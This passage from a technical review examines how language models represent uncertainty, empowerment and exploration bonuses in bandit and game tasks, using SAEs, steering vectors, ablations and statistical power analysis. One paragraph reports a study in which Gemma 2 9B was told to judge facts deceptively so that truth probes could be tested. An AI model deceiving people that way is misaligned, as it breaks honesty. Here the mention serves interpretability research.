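The SAE's design doesn't help identify what the latent means. The SAE had as many latents as the layer had neurons, and the penalty that keeps most latents inactive had a weight of only 10⁻⁶, because larger values made the reconstruction much worse. A penalty this weak does little to make each latent represent a single thing.

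### Switching the latents off

Setting each of these latents to zero tested whether the 70B model used it. Without the empowerment latent, the model relied even less on empowerment when it chose elements. Without the uncertainty latent, most of its answers were invalid, leaving too few valid trials for the regression.

Pan and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of causal control. That is reasonable for empowerment, because the model could still play and the weight changed in the expected direction. The uncertainty result shows only that the model needs this latent to play at all. Changing a latent that helped the model recognise element names or follow the answer format would have caused the same failure. Even small changes to the uncertainty latent's strength, in either direction, made performance much worse. If the latent were only a bonus, a moderate change should have altered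 which elements the model tried while leaving its answers valid.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty correlation peaked in layer 7 of 32. Zeroing the uncertainty signal there substantially lowered the regression weight on uncertainty, and the model discovered fewer elements. Zeroing the empowerment signal in layer 22 had little effect on the weight for either uncertainty or empowerment.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a model uses an exploration bonus, because a signal related to low counts seems to make the model more likely to choose little-used elements. But general damage could produce the same result, since a damaged model that kept repeating a few familiar combinations would also have a lower uncertainty weight. Pan and colleagues do not report ablating an unrelated latent in the same layer, which is the control Demircan and colleagues used. Pan and colleagues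 also describe the 8B intervention as setting "each layer's activation" to zero, so it is not entirely clear how much they removed.

A high correlation doesn't make a latent a good target for intervention. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that how easily people can interpret an SAE latent poorly predicts how well it steers a model. Choosing latents by how much amplifying them changed next-token probabilities improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier method. Among the latents chosen this way, interpretability and steering performance were no longer correlated.

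### Does the model think too fast?

Based on the order of the layers, Pan and colleagues also argue that the 70B model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has processed which elements are promising. The latent with the largest weight for predicting the choice was in layer 1, next to the uncertainty latent, while the empowerment latent was in layer 72. Empowerment also came last in the 8B model, where the signals for uncertainty, choice and empowerment peaked in layers 7, 15 and 22.

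One plausible mechanism for part of this is that information at an element's name in layer 72 can affect the final token only through the last eight layers, which leaves little room for comparing elements. Written reasoning would help because once a model has written that "human" is a promising element, it can process that statement from the first layer onwards. DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer and more varied reasoning than GPT-4o in this game. But the researchers examined the activations of only the two Llama models, so DeepSeek-R1's success suggests that reasoning helps but doesn't confirm the explanation based on layers.

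The layer-1 result doesn't show that the model has already chosen. If a player usually picks water, the word "water" predicts the choice even before the first layer. To choose, the model also has to compare elements, and the activations at an element's name can't contain information about elements that come later in the prompt.

The weights may not be comparable across layers either. The 70B model's largest weight was 1.08, so increasing the latent by one unit raises an element's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 75%. A latent with the same information but activations a tenth the size would have a weight ten times as large. Pan and colleagues don't mention putting the latents on a common scale, and activations in the residual stream tend to grow as more layers add to them. Early layers could therefore have the largest weights even if they don't predict the choice best.

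The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from the group's own ablation. Removing a latent in layer 72 of the 70B model changed how much empowerment affected its choice, which should not have happened if the model had settled that choice in the first few layers. The choice was therefore still open at layer 72, though the model may make too little use of empowerment because the signal is weak or arrives late.

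### Steering with action entropy

In 2024, Rahn and colleagues tested language models on bandit problems, mainly using Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. The model chose between two buttons whose rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and wrote a short thought before each choice. Even when both buttons had an average reward of 100, the model usually kept choosing the same one after a few rounds. Raising the sampling temperature barely changed this, even at temperatures where the model stopped producing valid answers.

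The group measured indecision by having the model answer each prompt 25 times. If π(a) is the share of valid answers that choose button a, the action entropy is

h = −Σₐ π(a) ln π(a)

A split of 20 to 5 gives an entropy of 0.50, and 25 identical choices give 0. The maximum for two buttons is ln 2, or about 0.69.

They then recorded the activations z at the last token of every prompt, before the model had written anything, and calculated the steering vector

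u = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₜ hₖₜ (zₖₜ − z̄ₖ)

where k is the run, t is the round, z̄ₖ is the average activation in that run, and Z is the sum of all the entropies. Because the deviations from z̄ₖ add up to zero within each run, subtracting that run's average entropy from hₖₜ wouldn't change the result. The vector therefore measures how each neuron varies together with entropy over the course of a run.

Suppose entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50 to 0 over three rounds. A neuron with activations of 3, 2 and 1 gets a value of 0.58 in the vector, and a neuron with constant activation gets 0. A neuron that tracks only the round number, with activations of 1, 2 and 3, gets −0.58. Since entropy usually fell quickly as the model played, the vector probably contains a lot of information about how far the game has progressed.

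In new runs, the researchers added twice this vector to layer 16 at every token the model generated. The model switched buttons more often and committed less quickly. Its written thoughts included more words such as "uncertainty" and "volatility" and fewer such as "superior" and "reinforces". A vector from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines, and a vector from the slot machine version worked in the button game. Results were similar with DBRX, another open-weight model.

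The vector worked best in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 16. As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the vector, which keeps their size and spread but changes the direction. The shuffled vector had no effect on entropy, so the original effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its size. But the control doesn't rule out that a vector for "this is an early round" would have had the same effect. The researchers could test this by building a second vector from the round number and comparing the two.

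The steering also affected the written thought, so the model may have explored because it had just written that the other button deserved another try. The group's example suggests that the thought's influence on the choice depends on the stage of the game. The probability of choosing each button shifted as the model wrote its thought in round 4, but the thought made no difference to the choice in round 17.

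Steering worked for Rahn and colleagues but not in the poster, and their methods differ in at least two relevant ways. Rahn and colleagues took activations just before the model answered, where Ye and colleagues also found that steering vectors worked better. Rahn and colleagues also subtracted each run's average, which they found essential in early experiments.

### Indecision and uncertainty about an arm

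Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its decisions. This uncertainty is about which action to take next, and it can be high even when the model has good estimates of both arms' values, or low when its estimate of one is poor.

The table shows this for a simple agent that picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(Q/2). With a reward standard deviation of 10, the uncertainty about an arm's mean is its standard error, 10/√N.

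| Pulls of A and B | Average rewards of A and B | Standard error of A | Standard error of B | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 4 | 100 and 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 100 and 1 | 105 and 95 | 1 | 10 | 0.04 |

The agent is equally undecided in the first two cases, although it knows far less about the arms in the second. In the third, it is nearly certain to choose A, although it knows almost nothing about B. A UCB agent would explore B in the third case. With a bonus scaled to these rewards, 10√(2 ln t / N), the estimated value plus the bonus is 108 for A and 125 for B, so the agent would be certain to choose B and the entropy of its choice would be 0.

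Entropy is also a single number for the whole choice, so it can't indicate which arm the agent knows less about, which an exploration bonus must do. Raising entropy produces random exploration rather than the directed exploration that a bonus produces.

An exploration bonus is hard to distinguish from more random choice in this experiment. Once the model has committed to one of the two buttons, the other is always the less-tried one, so anything that makes the model less decided will also make it choose the less-tried button more often. The steering vector has a similar problem, because entropy was highest in early rounds, when both buttons had few pulls. The vector could include some information about the model's uncertainty about the buttons, but the experiment doesn't show this.

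### Switching between groups of animals

*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (September 2026) looked for exploration in a task without rewards. The researchers asked five open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models tended to name several related animals, such as farm animals, and then switch to another group. The researchers treated staying in a group as exploitation and switching as exploration.

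A classifier trained on the activations just before each animal's name could partly predict a switch. For Gemma 2 9B, it scored a randomly chosen switch higher than a randomly chosen non-switch 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The training and test data contained different animal groups, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by learning which groups the model tended to leave. The signal also grew stronger as the model named more animals from the same group.

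Adding, at layer 26, a steering vector made from the classifier's weights raised the rate at which Gemma switched groups from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 7%. The controls were random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the steering vector. At the most effective layers, the steering vector's effect clearly differed from theirs in all five models, though results varied considerably across models and layers. Subtracting the vector worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

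Like the shuffled vector, this control can't show what the direction represents. In the example given for the subtracted vector, Gemma repeats cow, goat and horse several times. A model stuck in a loop also switches groups less often, so part of the drop could come from repetition rather than a stronger preference for exploiting a group.

The model also probably switches groups for a reason other than an exploration bonus. The researchers estimated which words the activations in each layer made more likely, and counted how many of the top 25 were unused animals from the current group. As this number fell, the model became more likely to switch. The probability of the next word was also lower just before a switch. The model seems to leave a group when it is running out of good candidates, much as a forager leaves a patch with little food left. That requires a signal that the current group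 is becoming less valuable, but not a bonus for groups the model has rarely visited.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes earlier steering failures, which are a reason to be cautious about a steering result from one task and one favourable layer.

### Counts, indecision and a bonus

The best evidence is for a signal of the model's own uncertainty about which action to choose. Rahn and colleagues used a vector to raise Mixtral's action entropy in actual bandit problems, making its choices less certain. The effect depended on the vector's direction and carried over to another description of the task. The vector may also contain other information, such as the stage of the game.

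The evidence for a signal related to counts is weaker. The latents in the two Llama models correlate with how rarely the model has used an element, and a model could easily compute such a signal from repeated words. But the names of the elements or their position in the prompt could explain some or all of the correlation, and there is some evidence that the signal encourages exploration in the 8B model only.

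No study has shown that a language model adds an exploration bonus to a value estimate. The model would need to represent the bonus separately for each arm, and the bonus would have to rise as the arm's pull count falls and make the model more likely to choose that arm even when its value estimate stays the same. Little Alchemy 2 could have provided a partial test because it has measures of both uncertainty and empowerment, but Pan and colleagues looked for each separately and didn't test whether any latent matched their sum or whether later layers combined them.

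A two-armed bandit could show more clearly whether a vector like that of Rahn and colleagues controls a model's exploration bonus or its indecision. Suppose arm A has averaged a reward of 103 over 4 pulls and arm B has averaged 100 over 40, so the arm with the higher average is also the less-tried one. Increasing the exploration bonus should make the model more likely to choose A, while increasing indecision should make a model that favours A less likely to choose it.

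## What does a failure to find these quantities show?

When researchers search a model's activations and find no value estimate or exploration bonus, they can draw narrow or broad conclusions. The narrowest is that no single neuron tracks either quantity at one token, and the broadest is that the model doesn't explore by weighing value and bonus. A broad conclusion needs evidence against every form the quantities could take, and even the narrowest needs enough prompts to detect a weak signal.

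### Four conclusions

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No single neuron tracks the quantity at this token | An upper limit on every neuron's correlation with it |
| No linear probe can read the quantity | An upper limit on R² at every layer and plausible token, for each way the model might encode it |
| The quantity is absent from the activations | Failures of non-linear probes and activation patching as well, using methods that succeed on positive controls |
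| The model does not explore by value and bonus | Choices that don't favour less-tried arms, or interventions on the bonus that don't affect choices |

The claim that a quantity is absent from the activations is almost always false if taken literally. Two histories that give blue different value estimates are different texts, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer almost certainly gives different texts different vectors at the last token. Two texts can share a vector only if the weights take exceptional values, which random initialisation has zero probability of producing and ordinary training doesn't lead to. The proof doesn't cover models that round their numbers to a few bits, but the researchers also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same vector.

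The last vector therefore determines blue's value estimate, pull count and bonus, but extracting them could take a lot of work. The group's algorithm recovers a text by trying possible tokens one position at a time, and it needs the vectors from every position. So "absent" has to mean that the model has not computed the quantity in a form its later layers can easily use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the related point that a more flexible probe may better estimate whether information is present at all, while a linear probe tests only whether it is linearly decodable.

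A model can also represent an exploration bonus that can be decoded from its activations without using it to choose. The conclusion about how the model explores can therefore be true even if the other three conclusions are false.

### How many prompts a search needs

Suppose a researcher has 200 independent prompts and tests all 131,072 neurons in Llama 3 8B's residual stream against one quantity. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a neuron that tracks the quantity. To calculate the power, the researcher can use Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which turns a correlation r into a number whose sampling error is almost normal, with standard deviation 1/√(n − 3) for n prompts.

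For a neuron with a true correlation of 0.30, the calculation goes like this:

1. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 131,072, which gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. To pass, a result must lie 5.08 standard deviations from zero.
2. With 200 prompts, one standard deviation is 1/√197, or 0.071. The observed correlation must therefore be at least 0.35.
3. The true correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.310 after the transformation, which is 4.34 standard deviations from zero.
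4. The neuron passes only if chance adds another 0.73 standard deviations, which happens about 23% of the time.

The researcher would miss this neuron about three times out of four. Reaching 80% power takes about 370 prompts.

| True correlation | Variance explained | Power with 200 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.01% | 3,480 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 1.3% | 860 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 23% | 370 |
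| 0.40 | 16% | 81% | 200 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 99.6% | 120 |

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neurons have similar activations. If all 32 layers were copies of one another, a permutation test would in effect correct for only 4,096 neurons, and the power to detect a correlation of 0.30 would rise to about 49%.

A signal that appears in several neurons is also easier to detect. If ten neurons with independent noise each had a correlation of 0.30, the researcher would find at least one about 93% of the time. But in the earlier example of 400 neurons that each correlate with the value estimate at 0.10, a search with 200 prompts would miss all of them about 95% of the time, even though their average explains 80% of the variance in the value estimate.

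### Supporting a claim of absence

A correlation that fails to reach significance may still be large enough to matter, and a very large sample can make a trivial correlation significant. A researcher who wants to argue that a model lacks one of these quantities should therefore decide beforehand how small a correlation would be negligible.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out correlations stronger than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.20, a result passes at the 5% level if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20. An observed correlation of 0.02 with 200 prompts has an interval from −0.10 to 0.14, so it passes with a limit of 0.20 but fails with a limit of 0.10. If the true correlation is zero, the researcher needs about 850 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with the 0.10 limit.

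These figures are for one neuron chosen in advance. To conclude that no neuron in the model has a correlation of 0.30 or more, the researcher has to rule one out for all 131,072. With 200 prompts, every neuron's observed correlation would have to be below 0.19, but about 900 unrelated neurons would exceed 0.19 by chance. If the neurons are independent and none tracks the quantity, the researcher needs about 435 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a correlation of 0.30 or more in every neuron. Ruling out correlations of 0.10 or more with the same chance takes about 4,100 prompts.

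For linear probes, the researcher needs an upper limit on how much any weighted sum of neurons could explain. A poor score on new histories doesn't provide one, because the probe may have had too little data to find the right weights. One option is to fit all 4,096 neurons at a layer without a penalty and correct the R² on the fitted data for the number of weights:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − 4,096 − 1)

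With the 6,000 histories in the five-button test described earlier, an uninformative layer would have an adjusted R² of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A result near zero would mean that any linear signal explains at most roughly 5% of the variation in the target, provided the prediction errors are about equally variable across histories.

A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here one hypothesis is that the correlation is zero, and the other has to specify which correlations are likely if it isn't. Suppose that under this alternative, the transformed correlation has a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ. If s is 1/√(n − 3) and z is the observed transformed correlation divided by s, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is

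√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²))

For a correlation of 0.02 with 200 prompts and τ = 0.30, the Bayes factor in favor of no correlation is about 4.2. A researcher who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no correlation at 81%. With τ = 0.10, the factor falls to 1.7, because 200 prompts can barely distinguish a weak correlation from none. The researcher should therefore report τ along with the result.

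### Finding one example and ruling out all of them

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of what a finite number of experiments can establish about how a network works. The theory depends on the information distance, D*, which is the average evidence per trial that separates the network's real mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which a given claim would be false. A procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, with an error rate of at most α, needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average, and no number of trials is enough if D* is zero. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, the minimum average is about 300 trials.

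The work needed to support a claim also depends on its form. A single example can show that some neuron tracks blue's value, but showing that no neuron does requires evidence about every neuron. The group measured this difference on attention heads in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from a second prompt that had a different correct answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

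They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some small set of heads was enough to switch the answer at a given rate, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each claim. They also confirmed all 118 claims that no single head, or no pair of heads, was enough. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000, since a model had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs.

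Researchers can therefore show that a quantity is absent if they can list and test every candidate. This is feasible for the neurons of Llama 3 8B. Directions are harder to test because there are infinitely many, although the adjusted R² covers all of them at one layer and token. No comparable calculation covers every non-linear code, so any claim that a quantity is absent always depends on an assumption about which codes are plausible.

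*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes a more favourable view of null results, arguing that the failure of all attempted probes is strong evidence that the information is missing, though later findings could overturn that conclusion. This argument is reasonable when the attempts cover many kinds of probe, token and target, but weak when a researcher has tried only one of each.

### Other reasons for finding nothing

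*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may have low accuracy because the information is absent or because the probe is not expressive enough. Research on the board game Othello shows that these two explanations can be difficult to distinguish.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of legal moves, then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear ones succeeded. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained model and 26.2% on an untrained one. Someone who had tried only linear probes could have concluded that the model didn't track the board.

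The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same model stores whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0% accuracy, while one for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. Always guessing the most common colour for each square and move was right 61.8% of the time. When the researchers shifted the activations along the directions found by the second probe, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

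A bandit player could use a similar code. Suppose a model with two buttons compares the button it pressed last with the other one. It holds

D = s × (Q for blue − Q for green)

where s is 1 if the last press was blue and −1 if it was green. If each is equally likely whatever the values, D has no correlation with blue's lead over green, and a weighted sum of D and s doesn't predict that lead either. Multiplying D by s recovers it exactly. A researcher who probed for "the last button's lead" would find a perfect linear code, but one who probed for "blue's lead" would find nothing.

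If linear methods still fail to find a quantity after a researcher has tried several such codes, that is some evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that linear methods work surprisingly well in many settings, and offers a theory of why. But the survey of the linear representation hypothesis describes work in which non-linear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

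The researcher may also have looked at the wrong token or the wrong stage of the game. Late in Othello games, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. A model playing a bandit might similarly compare the buttons for 20 rounds and then keep pressing the one it had favoured. A search that used only long histories could miss the comparison.

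Some models may be too weak at the task to need these quantities. A researcher can check by turning some of one arm's losses into wins and seeing whether the model's preference for that arm increases. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect the model to use a value estimate, and the null result doesn't show how a model that plays better works.

The meaning of a failure also depends on who made the choices. If UCB made them, the language model never had to decide when to explore, so it did not need a bonus for choices of its own. It might still track UCB's bonus to predict UCB's next choice, much as Llama 3 70B seemed to track another player's values in the grid task. But it could also make decent predictions in simpler ways, such as by expecting UCB to press a button it has not pressed for a while.

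Finally, the model may lack these quantities because it follows a different rule. Copying the most frequent action, as Gemma 2 2B mostly did, requires a count but no value estimate. Researchers should therefore also search for quantities that other rules would use, such as the last reward or the pull count. If the same method clearly finds the last reward but not the average reward, the evidence that the model doesn't represent the average is much stronger than if the method finds neither.

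### Positive controls

The best control for a search for an exploration bonus would be a model known to compute one. A transformer trained to imitate UCB comes close. Schmied and colleagues trained one version of Gemma 2 on 32,000 UCB games with written calculations, and another with only the chosen actions. Both had regret comparable to UCB's. The second version is especially useful as a control because any calculation has to take place in its activations.

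The researcher would first have to check that this model behaves as if it had a bonus, since the imitators in *When Greedy Wins* learned a different formula from UCB's. One check is whether the model prefers the less-tried of two arms with equal averages. Even a model that passes might represent only the sum of value and bonus, so the search should include that sum. Using a small transformer with weights set by hand, as in the proof by Lin and colleagues, would remove this doubt, but a search that works on such a simple network might not work on Llama.

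Another control is to print the bonuses in the prompt, as Nie and colleagues did in their algorithm-guided prompts. If a probe can't read a printed bonus at the tokens for its digits, something is wrong with the probe or the recordings. Failure at the final token is harder to interpret, because the model may not have copied the number there. Success doesn't show that the probe could detect a rough estimate the model calculated from fifty lines of text, since that is harder than reading digits.

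Researchers can also plant a signal in real activations. To give an unrelated neuron a correlation of 0.30 with the bonus, they rescale the bonus to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiply it by 0.31 times the neuron's standard deviation, and add the result to the neuron's activation. They then run the whole search, record whether it finds that neuron, and repeat the process many times. With 200 prompts and a Bonferroni correction, the search should find the neuron about 23% of the time.

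The researchers can vary the strength of a planted signal and spread it across more neurons to find the weakest signal that each method reliably detects. This control takes little compute and no further training, but it covers only the kinds of encoding they choose to plant.

### What choices can show

Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the model's choices alone may not settle the matter. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical responses to every input at a given delay. In one, signals passed back and forth among all the units, while in the other they ran along a single chain. For experiments that record only inputs and outputs at that delay, D* is zero, so no number of trials can distinguish the two networks. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

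A model can choose as if it had an exploration bonus without storing one. For example, *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the decision-pretrained transformer explored very effectively when a program sampled actions from the model's probabilities.

A model's behaviour still limits what can be happening inside it. If a model answers immediately and consistently prefers the less-tried of two arms with equal averages, information about the pull counts must reach its final token. Apart from a final rescaling, the difference between the two arms' logits is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations at that token. A good enough linear probe on that layer should therefore detect the preference, and if it finds nothing, the test is probably faulty. However, a successful probe may be detecting only the preference, not a separate exploration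 bonus.

Being able to decode an exploration bonus also doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model failed to properly use information it contained. On trials where the model had answered incorrectly, a linear probe identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much a probe's weights reveal about what a model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements deceptively, and expressed a probe for truth in terms of SAE latents. Of the latents that mattered most to the probe, only 11% to 14% were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing latents in both groups changed 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

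When the group chose the latents on half the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12% and 8.5%. Some difference was to be expected because the group had chosen the shared latents partly for their effect on the answer. The results still show that a probe can depend heavily on features that have little influence on what the model does.

A model's choices are most informative when they count against an exploration bonus. If a model never favours the less-tried of two arms with equal average rewards, it probably isn't using a bonus, whatever its activations contain. The main exception is a model that also tends to repeat familiar choices, which could cancel out a real bonus. A researcher would then have to intervene on each tendency separately to see its effect.

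### How far the Llama 3 8B result goes

Cohen and colleagues checked single neurons in Llama 3 8B at the token for the selected colour, using histories from UCB. Their result only partly supports the narrowest conclusion, that no single neuron tracks the value estimate or the exploration bonus at that token, because they report neither the number of prompts nor upper limits on the correlations. With a Bonferroni correction for both quantities, they would have had 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.41 with 200 prompts, or at least 0.13 with 2,000.

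The classifier that distinguished greedy from anti-greedy histories is a partial positive control. Its success shows that the recorded activations contained information about the history, but not that a search of single neurons could have detected a value estimate or an exploration bonus.

The result doesn't show that the quantities are absent, or even that linear probes would fail to find them, since the group doesn't report any probes for these quantities. It also doesn't show how Llama explores, because the choices in those histories came from UCB.

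Failing to find a single neuron that stores a value estimate is only weak evidence that a model has no such estimate, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose that one in five models with a value estimate stores it in a single neuron at the token tested, and that the search has an 80% chance of finding that neuron and a 5% chance of a false alarm when no such neuron exists. The search would then find nothing in 80% of the models that have a value estimate and 95% of those that don't. Someone who thought Llama was equally likely to have one or not should lower that probability from 50% to about 46%.
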